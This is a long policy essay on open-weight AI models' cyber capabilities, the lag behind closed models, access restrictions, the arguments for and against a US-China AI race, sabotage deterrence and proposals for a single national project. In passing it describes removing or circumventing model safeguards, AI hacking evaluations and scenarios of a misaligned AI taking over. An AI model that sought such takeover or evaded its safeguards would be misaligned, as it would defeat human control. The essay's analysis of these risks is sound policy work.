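In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to say how much open models added to dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. They also found that researchers disagreed partly because their studies covered different steps in assessing the risk.

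There is now much better evidence about hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which UK AISI wrote with its American counterpart, describes a simulation in which an attacker with a foothold in a small company's network tries to take it over. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the strongest open model at hacking in June 2026, averaged 11 steps. Kimi K3, released in July, averaged 17 and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American closed models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts.

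Whether K3 added any risk depends on what it is compared with. In the test, it could do nothing that the closed models couldn't, but the testers had switched off those models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The criminal's realistic alternatives were an older open model, a closed model with its safeguards on, or a skilled accomplice. K3 clearly improved on the older open model. But the simulated network had no active defenders, so the result applies more to small, neglected networks than to well-defended ones.

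The baseline for comparison also shifts with each release. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's software into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, launched in August, scored 54 per cent in the company's own tests, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. K3 improved on the best earlier open model by 8 points and GLM-5.3 improved on K3 by 22, a total gain of 30 points over what people could download in June. If every developer compares its model only with the latest rival, nobody measures the total increase. A regulator could avoid this by also comparing each release with the models available on a fixed earlier date.

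Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, mainly because its safeguards were weak. They work at Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but they acknowledged that defenders can use the model too.

These tests measure ability, and there is less evidence of actual harm. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions that researchers found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This shows that attackers use open tools, but these attackers might have succeeded without them.

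### How far behind are open models?

If open models trail closed ones by a few months, the latest closed models give a rough preview of what everyone will soon be able to download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the delay by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as the open model on a general index of ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model on 3 December 2026, matched a closed model released 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

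Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI found an average delay of four months between January and May 2026. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. For hacking, AISI found a delay of four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written by Barry for Epoch AI, put the hacking delay at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and gives separate figures for tests with public and private questions.

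| Source | What it measures | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open model | 3 months |
| Raschka | General ability, best American open model | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for early 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, two open models | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
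| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different skills. An open model can be three months behind closed models overall and six months behind at hacking, especially after closed models suddenly get better at hacking, as they did in April 2026. Barry's figure also predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. The gap between scores on public and private tests suggests that some open models do better on familiar kinds of question than on new ones, perhaps because their developers practised on the public tests.

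An estimate of the delay will also be shorter if it is made just after a major open release than just before one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The delay has grown by a day every day since, and it will keep growing until someone publishes a better open model.

These figures compare models that the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company tests a model internally for two months before launch, open models trail that model by two months more than the table shows.

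### Can developers leave out the dangerous parts?

Most safeguards train a model not to use something it has learned. AISI says anyone with the weights can often reverse this training easily. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. Restoring the missing knowledge should be harder, because someone would have to collect the material and train the model on it.

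Moonshot tried to curb the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyber-related material from its training text and from the simulated tasks on which it practised, while keeping general programming. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported that the released model solved 81 per cent of the tasks on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these cuts.

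The cuts lowered the share of tasks that the model solved from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3 per cent, so the new model kept about five-sixths of the improvement that Moonshot would have made without the cuts. The likely reason is that hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. A model that can understand how a large program works can also find its flaws. When Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, the model's score for building attacks more than doubled, which *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes as more than the company intended.

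Filtering might work better for biology. A model doesn't need to know much about dangerous viruses to write software or summarise contracts, so a developer could remove that material at little commercial cost. But a user might still supply the missing information from scientific papers, and a capable model could reason from it. Filtering is therefore most useful where the dangerous knowledge is specialised and hard to find.

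Moonshot's reason for the cuts resembles the marginal-risk test. According to AsiaOne, the company did not want to publish weights that were better at hacking than every existing model. DeepSeek says its open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent on the same hacking test. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have scored higher than that without the cuts, and it scored slightly lower with them. However, Moonshot's rule would let an open model come close to the best closed model at hacking, and closed models keep improving. Moonshot also chooses the test and grades the results itself.

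### Attackers and defenders

An AI that finds software flaws can help both attackers and defenders. Zuckerberg expects defenders to win if everyone has such tools, and the discoveries of 2026 show that defenders can use them on a large scale. Fasano and colleagues say that organisations with early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai says its models have found over 2,400 vulnerabilities, and it rates more than 1,000 of them as critical or high in severity.

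Open models can also help defenders when closed models are unavailable to them because of safeguards. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, safeguards on American frontier models blocked its requests for help. Axios reports that the company used GLM-5.2 instead. Requests to investigate an attack can look much like requests to plan one, so safeguards against criminals will sometimes block victims too.

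But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it and users install the repair. Firefox's developers publish repairs in the browser's code before users receive the update, and Epoch AI tested how attackers could exploit that delay. The model GLM-5.3 turned these repairs into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Publishing a repair can therefore endanger users until they receive the update, and the best response is probably to deliver updates faster.

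A simple calculation shows how much repair speed matters. Suppose defenders find a set of flaws with a closed model and repair half of those remaining every *h* months. If attackers get an equally capable open model after *L* months, the share of flaws still open to them is

(1/2)^(*L*/*h*).

| Time to repair half the remaining flaws | Open after 3 months | Open after 5 months | Open after 7 months |
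|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 35% | 18% | 9% |
| 5 months | 66% | 50% | 38% |
| 10 months | 81% | 71% | 62% |

The repair times are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. Organisations that repair quickly gain a lot from a longer head start, while slow ones remain exposed even with one. If slow organisations could repair half their flaws in two months instead of ten, a three-month head start would leave 35 per cent of those flaws open. Extending the head start to seven months without speeding up repairs would leave 62 per cent open. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on resilience.

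The price of an attack matters too, and open models are often cheap. AISI estimated that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models it compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was less capable, but an attacker may not need the best model if seventy attempts with V4-Pro cost as much as one with a closed model. Low prices also help defenders, especially volunteers who maintain widely used software without a budget.

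These arguments apply less well to biology. A vaccine against a new virus takes far longer to reach everyone than a browser update does. A government could reasonably allow open models that are good at hacking but ban any that would help an amateur make a pathogen.

### Restricted access

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing. About five months later, Fasano and colleagues wrote that open models with similar abilities had arrived. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that progress in open models had made the question of who should have Mythos irrelevant.

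That is true if the aim was to keep such abilities away from criminals permanently. But if the aim was to give defenders a head start, the five months were useful, and the 10,000 vulnerabilities are the best evidence of that. How useful they were depends on how many of the vulnerabilities the software's owners fixed in that time.

Z.ai chose a shorter restriction, holding back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who believed that no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. If defenders had 10,000 known flaws and fixed half of those remaining every five months, adding two weeks to a five-month head start would let them fix about 300 more, a modest benefit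 from a delay that had little downside.

Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring systems protect only the service that Z.ai runs, since people who download the weights can run the model without them. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) likewise warned that users who host an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well these resist hostile prompts.

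Restricting access also gives power to whoever draws up the list of approved users. Large companies and government agencies are easy to vet, but a small hospital or a volunteer programmer may never get access. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), based on CNBC's reporting, says that Anthropic and OpenAI decided which organisations could use their latest models until July 2026, when the White House took over the decision. A White House official denied that the administration approves companies' releases. Whoever decides, firms left off the list have to compete with, and defend themselves against, organisations that have better tools. Open release avoids this problem by giving everyone access, but that includes criminals.

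### What governments are doing

The US administration's action plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish open models, partly so that other countries would build on American technology. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House planned to leave open models out of its voluntary testing of frontier models before release. About a week later, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (PYMNTS, 2026) described a revised plan under which open models could join the tests once they reached the frontier.

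Testing before release matters most for a model that nobody can recall, which makes the original exemption look backwards, but it makes more sense given the models already available. Ergo scores lower than Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's index, so anyone can already download a more capable open model from China. By the marginal-risk test, publishing Ergo probably added little danger, unless it is unusually good at something harmful. The same wouldn't be true of an American open model more capable than Kimi, which the revised plan would cover.

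A capability threshold of this kind needs a defined point of comparison. If models are compared with the most capable closed models, the threshold will rise every few months, and an open model that would have needed testing in spring will be exempt by autumn. A fixed threshold, such as the ability to take over a defended network without help, would still apply after closed models had passed it, but it would eventually restrict models whose abilities were already available to everyone. One way to avoid both problems is to require testing at a fixed level and base the decision to publish on marginal risk, using the tests to measure how much the new model adds.

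Washington has been more cautious about Chinese open models than about American ones, but it hasn't banned them. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials considered limits on government purchasing and security warnings. The Commerce Department also considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which would effectively have blocked Americans from using their technology without a licence. It had not done so by October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), which describes a mixture of purchasing bans, technical defences and support for American alternatives. A ban would restrict law-abiding American companies more than foreign hackers, who could still download the weights.

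China's authorities have promoted open release. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* celebrates Kimi K3. Open models let Chinese companies win users abroad who might hesitate to send their data to a service in China. But in October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting exports of AI tools that discover vulnerabilities. AsiaOne reports that the draft was still open for comment. These rules could conflict with open release if officials applied them to general-purpose models, because publishing a model's weights exports them to everyone at once.

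Countries that build no frontier models could keep using open ones if a foreign company or government cut off their access to others. A ban on open weights by the leading powers would leave these countries more dependent. But they would also suffer from any attacks that open models made easier, and their defences are often weaker, so they also have reason to want models tested before release.

No single government can decide whether the most capable models are free to download while several countries have capable developers, because one release in any country is enough to make a model available in the others. A country that forbids its companies to publish weights reduces the danger only if one of them would otherwise have published the most capable open model, or if other countries do the same.

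### Restriction and slowdown when the lag is short

A delay of three to seven months justifies restricting a closed model only if someone uses the time. Companies can find and fix flaws in that time, and governments can warn the operators of power grids and hospitals, but rebuilding those operators' old computer systems would take years. The US and its closest intelligence partners seem to have drawn a similar conclusion, since Risky Business reports that their cyber security agencies called on organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks.

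A short lag also limits what closed developers can achieve by slowing down alone. Suppose open models are *L* months behind and improve at the usual pace, while closed developers slow to a fraction *v* of that pace. Open models then catch up after

*L* / (1 − *v*) months.

If closed developers halve their speed and open developers keep theirs, a three-month lag disappears in six months and a lag of six and a half months in thirteen. After that, slowing down further would only put the closed developers behind.

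This assumes that open developers make progress independently, which is doubtful. They learn from what closed companies publish and sometimes train on the outputs of closed models. If half their progress depended on the pace of the closed frontier, they would slow down too, and catching up would take twice as long, or 12 and 26 months in these examples. Closed companies with stronger models they haven't released would have even more time. Chinese developers publish the leading open models, so how long an American slowdown could last depends partly on how much they could achieve without American models to learn from.

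## Does racing China make the United States safer?

If American companies slowed down alone, Chinese ones might catch up within a year or two. Supporters of racing conclude that the United States should speed up instead. They think a longer lead would protect the country from both the Chinese government and AI itself.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case at length in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*.

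1. Superintelligence would do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, so a country that had it could make decades of progress in military technology within a few years.
2. A lead of that size wins wars. In 1991 an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. It lost 292 people, while Iraq lost at least 20,000. Superintelligence might even let a country find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons.
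3. A dictatorship that won could rule for ever, because robot soldiers and police would never rebel.
4. Superintelligence is also dangerous to whoever builds it, and only a country with a comfortable lead could afford to stop for, say, six months to make it safe.
5. A treaty wouldn't hold, because each side would gain too much by breaking it.
6. Therefore the United States and its allies must get there first, and then use their lead to impose safety rules on everyone else.

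The third step doesn't require Americans to have better values. Aschenbrenner writes that he believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants people to be able to correct their mistakes. The fourth step is consistent with the 2013 racing model, in which a leader takes more precautions when the runner-up is further behind.

How long a lead must be to be decisive depends on how much AI speeds up military technology. Aschenbrenner expects a century of progress in less than a decade, a little over ten times the usual pace. At ten times the usual pace, a two-year lead would equal 20 years of ordinary progress, about the technological gap between the two sides in the Gulf War, but a three-month lead would equal only two and a half years. For three months to equal 25 years, military technology would have to advance a hundred times as fast as usual, and factories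 would have to keep up. Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could still be decisive if AI became far more capable than humans in that time, because superhuman hacking might disable an enemy's forces without any new factories.

Washington has taken up much of this language. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, unanimously approved its *2024 Report to Congress*, whose first recommendation was "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). It proposed multi-year contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and priority access to supplies. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called it "imperative" to win the race (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). In September 2026 President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum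 and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). In November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) described the United States as "the global leader in advanced computing and super intelligence technology".

### A game with two states

A small game with invented payoffs helps show where supporters and opponents of racing disagree. The United States and China each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, neither gains a lasting advantage and each gets 2. If racing causes a catastrophe, such as losing control of a superintelligence, both get −10.

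The table gives the American payoffs for three levels of risk. Each heading lists the percentage chance of catastrophe with one racer, then with two.

| | No risk | 10% and 15% | 20% and 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the US races | 4 | 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6 | 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 |
| Only China races | 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 |
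| Both race | 2 | 0.85 × 2 − 0.15 × 10 = 0.2 | 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1.6 |

If there is no risk of catastrophe, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. The United States does better by racing whether or not China does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China doesn't race, and 2 instead of 1 if China does. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if neither raced.

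With risks of 10 and 15 per cent, the United States does best by matching China's choice. It should hold back if China does (a payoff of 3 against 2.6) and race if China races (0.2 against −0.1). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither state gains by changing course alone.

With risks of 20 and 30 per cent, the United States does better to hold back, whatever China does. Even a state that expects to lose the race would rather not add to the danger.

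If a second racer always makes a catastrophe 1.5 times as likely, racing is the better choice in every case when the risk with only one racer is below about 7 per cent. Restraint is always better when that risk is above about 14 per cent. These thresholds depend on the payoffs, and several other beliefs can change them.

Someone who is sure that China will race should care most about how much American racing adds to the risk. If it added nothing, the United States would do better by racing, even if the risk were 50 per cent, because it would face the same risk if it didn't race.

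How bad losing would be also matters. Suppose the United States gets −5 instead of 1 when China wins, because it fears permanent domination by a dictatorship. Holding back is still the best reply to a China that holds back, because then nobody loses the race. But misjudging China does much more harm. At risks of 10 and 15 per cent, restraint is worthwhile with a loser's payoff of 1 unless the chance that China will race is above 57 per cent. With a payoff of −5, that limit falls to about 7 per cent.

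Finally, China may respond to what the United States does. If the loser's payoff stays at −5 and China has a 20 per cent chance of racing whatever the United States does, racing is worth 2.12 to the United States and holding back is worth 1.3. But if American racing raises that chance to 90 per cent, racing is worth only 0.44. Holding back is still worth 1.3, so it becomes the better choice.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a similar game without explicit probabilities. They start from a prisoner's dilemma, lower the payoff for mutual racing because of the dangers it creates, and lower the payoff for racing alone because they doubt that the winner could dominate. If the rival holds back, racing is then no better than restraint. They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, but they think no state has that certainty.

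### What racing adds to the danger

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant their opponents that AGI is feasible soon, that it would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else, that national security depends on who controls it, and that somebody else is racing or will race. They still think racing is a mistake, because it increases several dangers.

- A misaligned AI could take over.
- A small group could use an obedient AI to seize power.
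- A state that feared falling behind could start a preventive war.
- Rapid change could disrupt one institution after another until society broke down.
- People could gradually hand power to AI systems, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

Better alignment deals directly with only the first of these. A country could build an AI that did exactly what its leaders wanted and still provoke a war, or find that its leaders no longer needed its citizens.

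Racing also makes safety research less useful. A test that reveals a dangerous model does little good if nobody is willing to stop building it. If AI improves twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need the most capable models to study and to help with the research, so slowing AI development would slow safety work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true of technical research. But they point out that legislation, public debate and negotiations with China take time, and better models can speed them up only to a limited extent.

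Rendall and colleagues sort the dangers of a race into three groups: losing it, starting a war and losing control of AI. Two of the three researchers also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent judgements. The later paper covers in more detail how a race could lead to war.

A state under pressure might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating part of that decision. Governments can count missiles but can't easily count AI capabilities, so two rival states might each believe they would win. Either might also attack first if it feared the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. A large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, where the United States and China already risk fighting each other.

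Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that the United States and China would go to war over superintelligence. Political leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from an opponent with superintelligence. It is also hard to imagine either government attacking a nuclear power over what looks like a software project. The risk of war would grow if one side had clear evidence that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

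They reply to Aschenbrenner that a lead makes AI safer only if someone uses it for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration worries about misalignment, and add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could produce a dictator at home. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is well ahead offers Aschenbrenner some support, but the promise applies only when Anthropic is well ahead of every competitor, including American ones. A company two years ahead of China but two weeks ahead of another company in San Francisco has little time to spare. Aschenbrenner's fourth step therefore also requires American companies to stop racing each other.

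Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, concentrates on the claim that safety rules would cost the United States the race. He argues that this claim needs three things to be true:

1. A burst of unregulated speed produces a lead that lasts.
2. Safety rules slow developers down enough to matter.
3. Getting there first adds more to national security than hasty development takes away.

Abiri denies all three. On the second, he says that good rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty, but much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation, and AI safeguards aren't always cheap, as OpenAI's new monitoring shows. His case against the third is stronger. Rivals can steal or copy American models, so other countries may soon have a dangerous capability that companies rush to develop.

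A government can also accept only part of the case for racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as prioritizing speed, which means both avoiding rules that slow a country's own developers and trying to slow its competitors. Amodei wants to slow Chinese developers with export controls while pacing American ones. In the game, the United States would then lose less by holding back while China races.

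### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Chinese leaders talk about AI as a competition. According to Abiri, Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 that China should take the high ground in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he urged them to master advanced chips and basic software. A computer scientist wrote in the Communist Party's newspaper that AI is a commanding height in the competition between major powers. In its 2023 rules for generative AI, China dropped a draft requirement that companies get a licence before launching a service, but it kept political censorship and security assessments.

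American investigators believe China has a larger plan. The House committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded in November 2026 that "Beijing wants control of the full AI stack", from chips to finished products. *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial* (2026) reports the committee's allegation that China obtains semiconductor technology legally where it can, and through smuggling and fraud. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on the same ambition.

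A government would want chips and independence from foreign suppliers even if it had no interest in superintelligence. It could use the chips for economic growth, surveillance or ordinary weapons. A country that expects the United States to cut off its chips has a particularly good reason to make its own.

Rendall and colleagues think China doesn't yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. They see none of the secrecy and technology controls that went with the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, as saying that the story of a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Writing in 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that governments invest little in frontier models, that researchers still move between countries, and that companies publish the weights of many leading models. Chinese companies still publish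 their best models.

The two sides interpret China's release of open models in opposite ways. Congressional committees concluded in a joint investigation, published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), that the releases are part of a deliberate, state-backed strategy to make the world depend on Chinese technology. The chairmen compared this to the spread of cheap Huawei equipment through American telephone networks. They may be right, but releasing the models would be a strange way to pursue exclusive control of a decisive weapon, because the United States can download them too. It looks more like competition for customers and influence.

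Neither side has strong evidence. The committees rely partly on classified material, and their members gain politically from being tough on China. The academics are arguing against a race, and the absence of public signs proves little about a government that decides in private. The public evidence fits a contest over industry and military power better than a race to superintelligence. Better evidence of such a race would be a secret national project, a sudden end to the release of leading models, or the transfer of most of China's advanced chips to one laboratory.

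Aschenbrenner could accept this assessment of the present. He wrote in 2024 that China had not yet recognized the importance of AGI but would as AI became more impressive. If so, American restraint might only delay a Chinese effort. Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could prompt that effort.

*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares official and public reactions to R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after training it on chips Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. American officials concluded that the rules had gaps and needed tightening. Chinese state media concluded that the blockade had failed and that China should rely on its own technology. Each government could then point to the other's response as proof of a race. Ordinary users were less excited. Engineers on the Chinese site Zhihu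 noted that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software, while Reddit users discussed Nvidia's share price.

### How long could an American lead last?

Abiri's main evidence against a lasting American lead is a ranking based on users' votes, in which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Yet the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure, and American AI companies attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China. A percentage gap can exaggerate how far a rival has caught up, because it also shrinks as both sides approach full marks on a test. But the best Chinese open models also trail American ones by only a few months.

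The American lead may be longer than it appears because some models are unreleased, but whether it lasts depends largely on how well the United States can protect its chips and models.

The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, but it has allowed some exports of Nvidia's H200, a less advanced but still powerful model. Chinese companies have also been able to rent American chips in other countries' data centres. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides Chinese customers with computing power from Southeast Asia and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a *Fortune* commentary, puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips now in Chinese hands at $10 billion. Nvidia's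 chief executive told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws.

A new American rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres using advanced American chips now need a licence to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule also requires licences for sending such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to some American-owned buyers. According to Tang, overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must identify who is using the chips. These requirements close an obvious gap, but officials still have to find out whether a customer is hiding its owners.

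Export controls may also encourage China to build a chip industry that the United States can't influence. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that a Huawei chip made in China delivered a third to a half as much performance per dollar as an equivalent Nvidia chip. That is a serious disadvantage, but a government could overcome it by spending more. He also noted that the electricity capacity China had added in a decade was about equal to the total capacity of the United States. Controls therefore seem more likely to slow China for some years than to stop it.

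**Distillation**, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, saves a developer much of the work. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, The Next Web, September 2026). The House committees' investigation found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the training data.

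It is unclear how much distillation has contributed to the narrowing gap. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026) quotes an American official who said Washington considered it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique, and American companies use it too. It is hard to stop because a company that sells access to its model has to let customers see the answers.

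**Theft.** Stealing a model's weights would be faster still. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level is enough to stop a determined attack by a leading state. Most observers put AI companies at level two or three. Aschenbrenner is just as worried, and says a stolen model that can do AI research could let China start its own intelligence explosion. Thieves would still need enough chips to run the model, so the risk of theft makes export controls on chips more useful.

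Copying makes faster American development less useful for safety. Suppose that Chinese developers can copy every American model within four months. The American lead is then four months, however fast American companies work. If those companies doubled their speed, they would widen the gap in capability, which could matter in a war, but they wouldn't gain any time for safety research. They could also slow down without shortening the lead. In practice, Chinese developers also make progress of their own, so a large American slowdown would shorten it. But to the extent that China depends on copying, better security would provide more time for safety research than faster development would.

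This part of Aschenbrenner's argument has held up well, because he always insisted that the United States would waste its lead unless companies protected their secrets. Protecting them is useful even to someone who expects no race, since criminals and other governments can steal models too.

### Deterrence by sabotage

If a lead can't last and a treaty seems out of reach, states might deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed this in 2025 and called it "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain how it is meant to work.

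1. If one state builds superintelligence, the others face disaster whether it keeps control and dominates them or loses control and endangers everyone.
2. Attacking the project would be cheaper and more reliable than trying to outrun it. Rivals could begin with secret sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres.
3. Every government knows this, so none of them makes the attempt.

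In the game, sabotage makes racing alone less attractive. Suppose there is no risk of catastrophe, but a rival that holds back has a chance *k* of wrecking the racer's project, leaving the racer with 1 point instead of 4. Racing alone is then worth 4 − 3*k* points on average. This is less than the 3 points from mutual restraint if *k* is above one third, so sabotage can deter a racer even if it isn't certain to succeed. This assumes the racer doesn't retaliate.

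One of the main objections to threatening rival AI projects with sabotage is the risk of retaliation. As projects improve their defences, perhaps by using AI to find and fix weaknesses, secret sabotage and cyberattacks may stop working. That would leave only missiles, and firing missiles at a nuclear power's data centres could start a nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues' doubt about preventive war also applies here, because a threat won't deter anyone if nobody expects the government to carry it out.

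Governments would also have to know when to attack. A missile silo is hard to mistake for anything else, but a data centre training a superintelligence may look like one that runs a chatbot. A state might bomb the wrong building, or miss a project its rival had hidden.

Deterrence works only if everyone understands the threat. A government that thinks superintelligence is a fantasy may cross the line without knowing it exists. By the time all the important governments took the danger seriously enough for MAIM to work, they might be able to negotiate, or they might already be racing.

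The threat would probably also weaken over time. Attacks on large data centres don't stop researchers from finding more efficient training methods, and better methods and chips would eventually let a state build dangerous AI with less equipment, spread over more places.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still don't reject deterrence. It could hold back the most advanced projects for some time, and although it risks nuclear war, so does a race. They can't say which risk is greater. They also fear that rivals under deterrence would train AI systems to outmanoeuvre and overpower enemies, and such training is poorly suited to teaching an AI not to seek power.

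## Should one government-backed project replace the competing companies?

A long lead over China won't give American companies time for precautions while they are racing each other. The government could end the domestic race by merging the leading developers or shutting down all but one. Whether that would make anyone safer depends on who would own the remaining project's models and who could stop it from misusing them.

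### Three designs

Proposals for a single project borrow from the F-35 fighter jet program, the European particle physics laboratory CERN, and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

| | National project (Manhattan) | Allied partnership (F-35) | International laboratory (CERN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the models? | The government | Governments and companies, on terms they negotiate before joining | The member states jointly |
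| Who decides on their use? | The president and senior officials | Mainly the US government, after consulting allies and companies | The member states, by consensus or vote |
| What happens to private developers? | The government buys them, seizes them or shuts them out of frontier work | They become paid partners, and the project later absorbs their frontier work | They can supply equipment and staff, but members must stop them from building rival models |

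In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) considers a fully national project very unlikely. Buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would lead to long court battles. Even the "Manhattan Project-like program" that a congressional commission recommended in 2024 would rely on contracts with private companies.

Belfield prefers an allied partnership modelled on the F-35 programme, in which Lockheed Martin leads the work and allied governments share the cost, with access to the technology depending partly on what they contribute. In an AI pilot, the partners would order the next generation of chips, build a computing cluster in the United States and train one frontier model. If that went well, they would build larger clusters and eventually absorb the remaining private and national projects, perhaps by arranging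 for chipmakers to sell their best chips only to the partnership for a time. The partnership would compete with those projects until it absorbed them.

The allies would have some leverage, because a Dutch company makes essential chipmaking machines and a Taiwanese one makes most of the leading chips. But Belfield expects Washington to make the final decisions. Allies could complain or leave, though leaving would be hard for a country that relies on American troops for defence.

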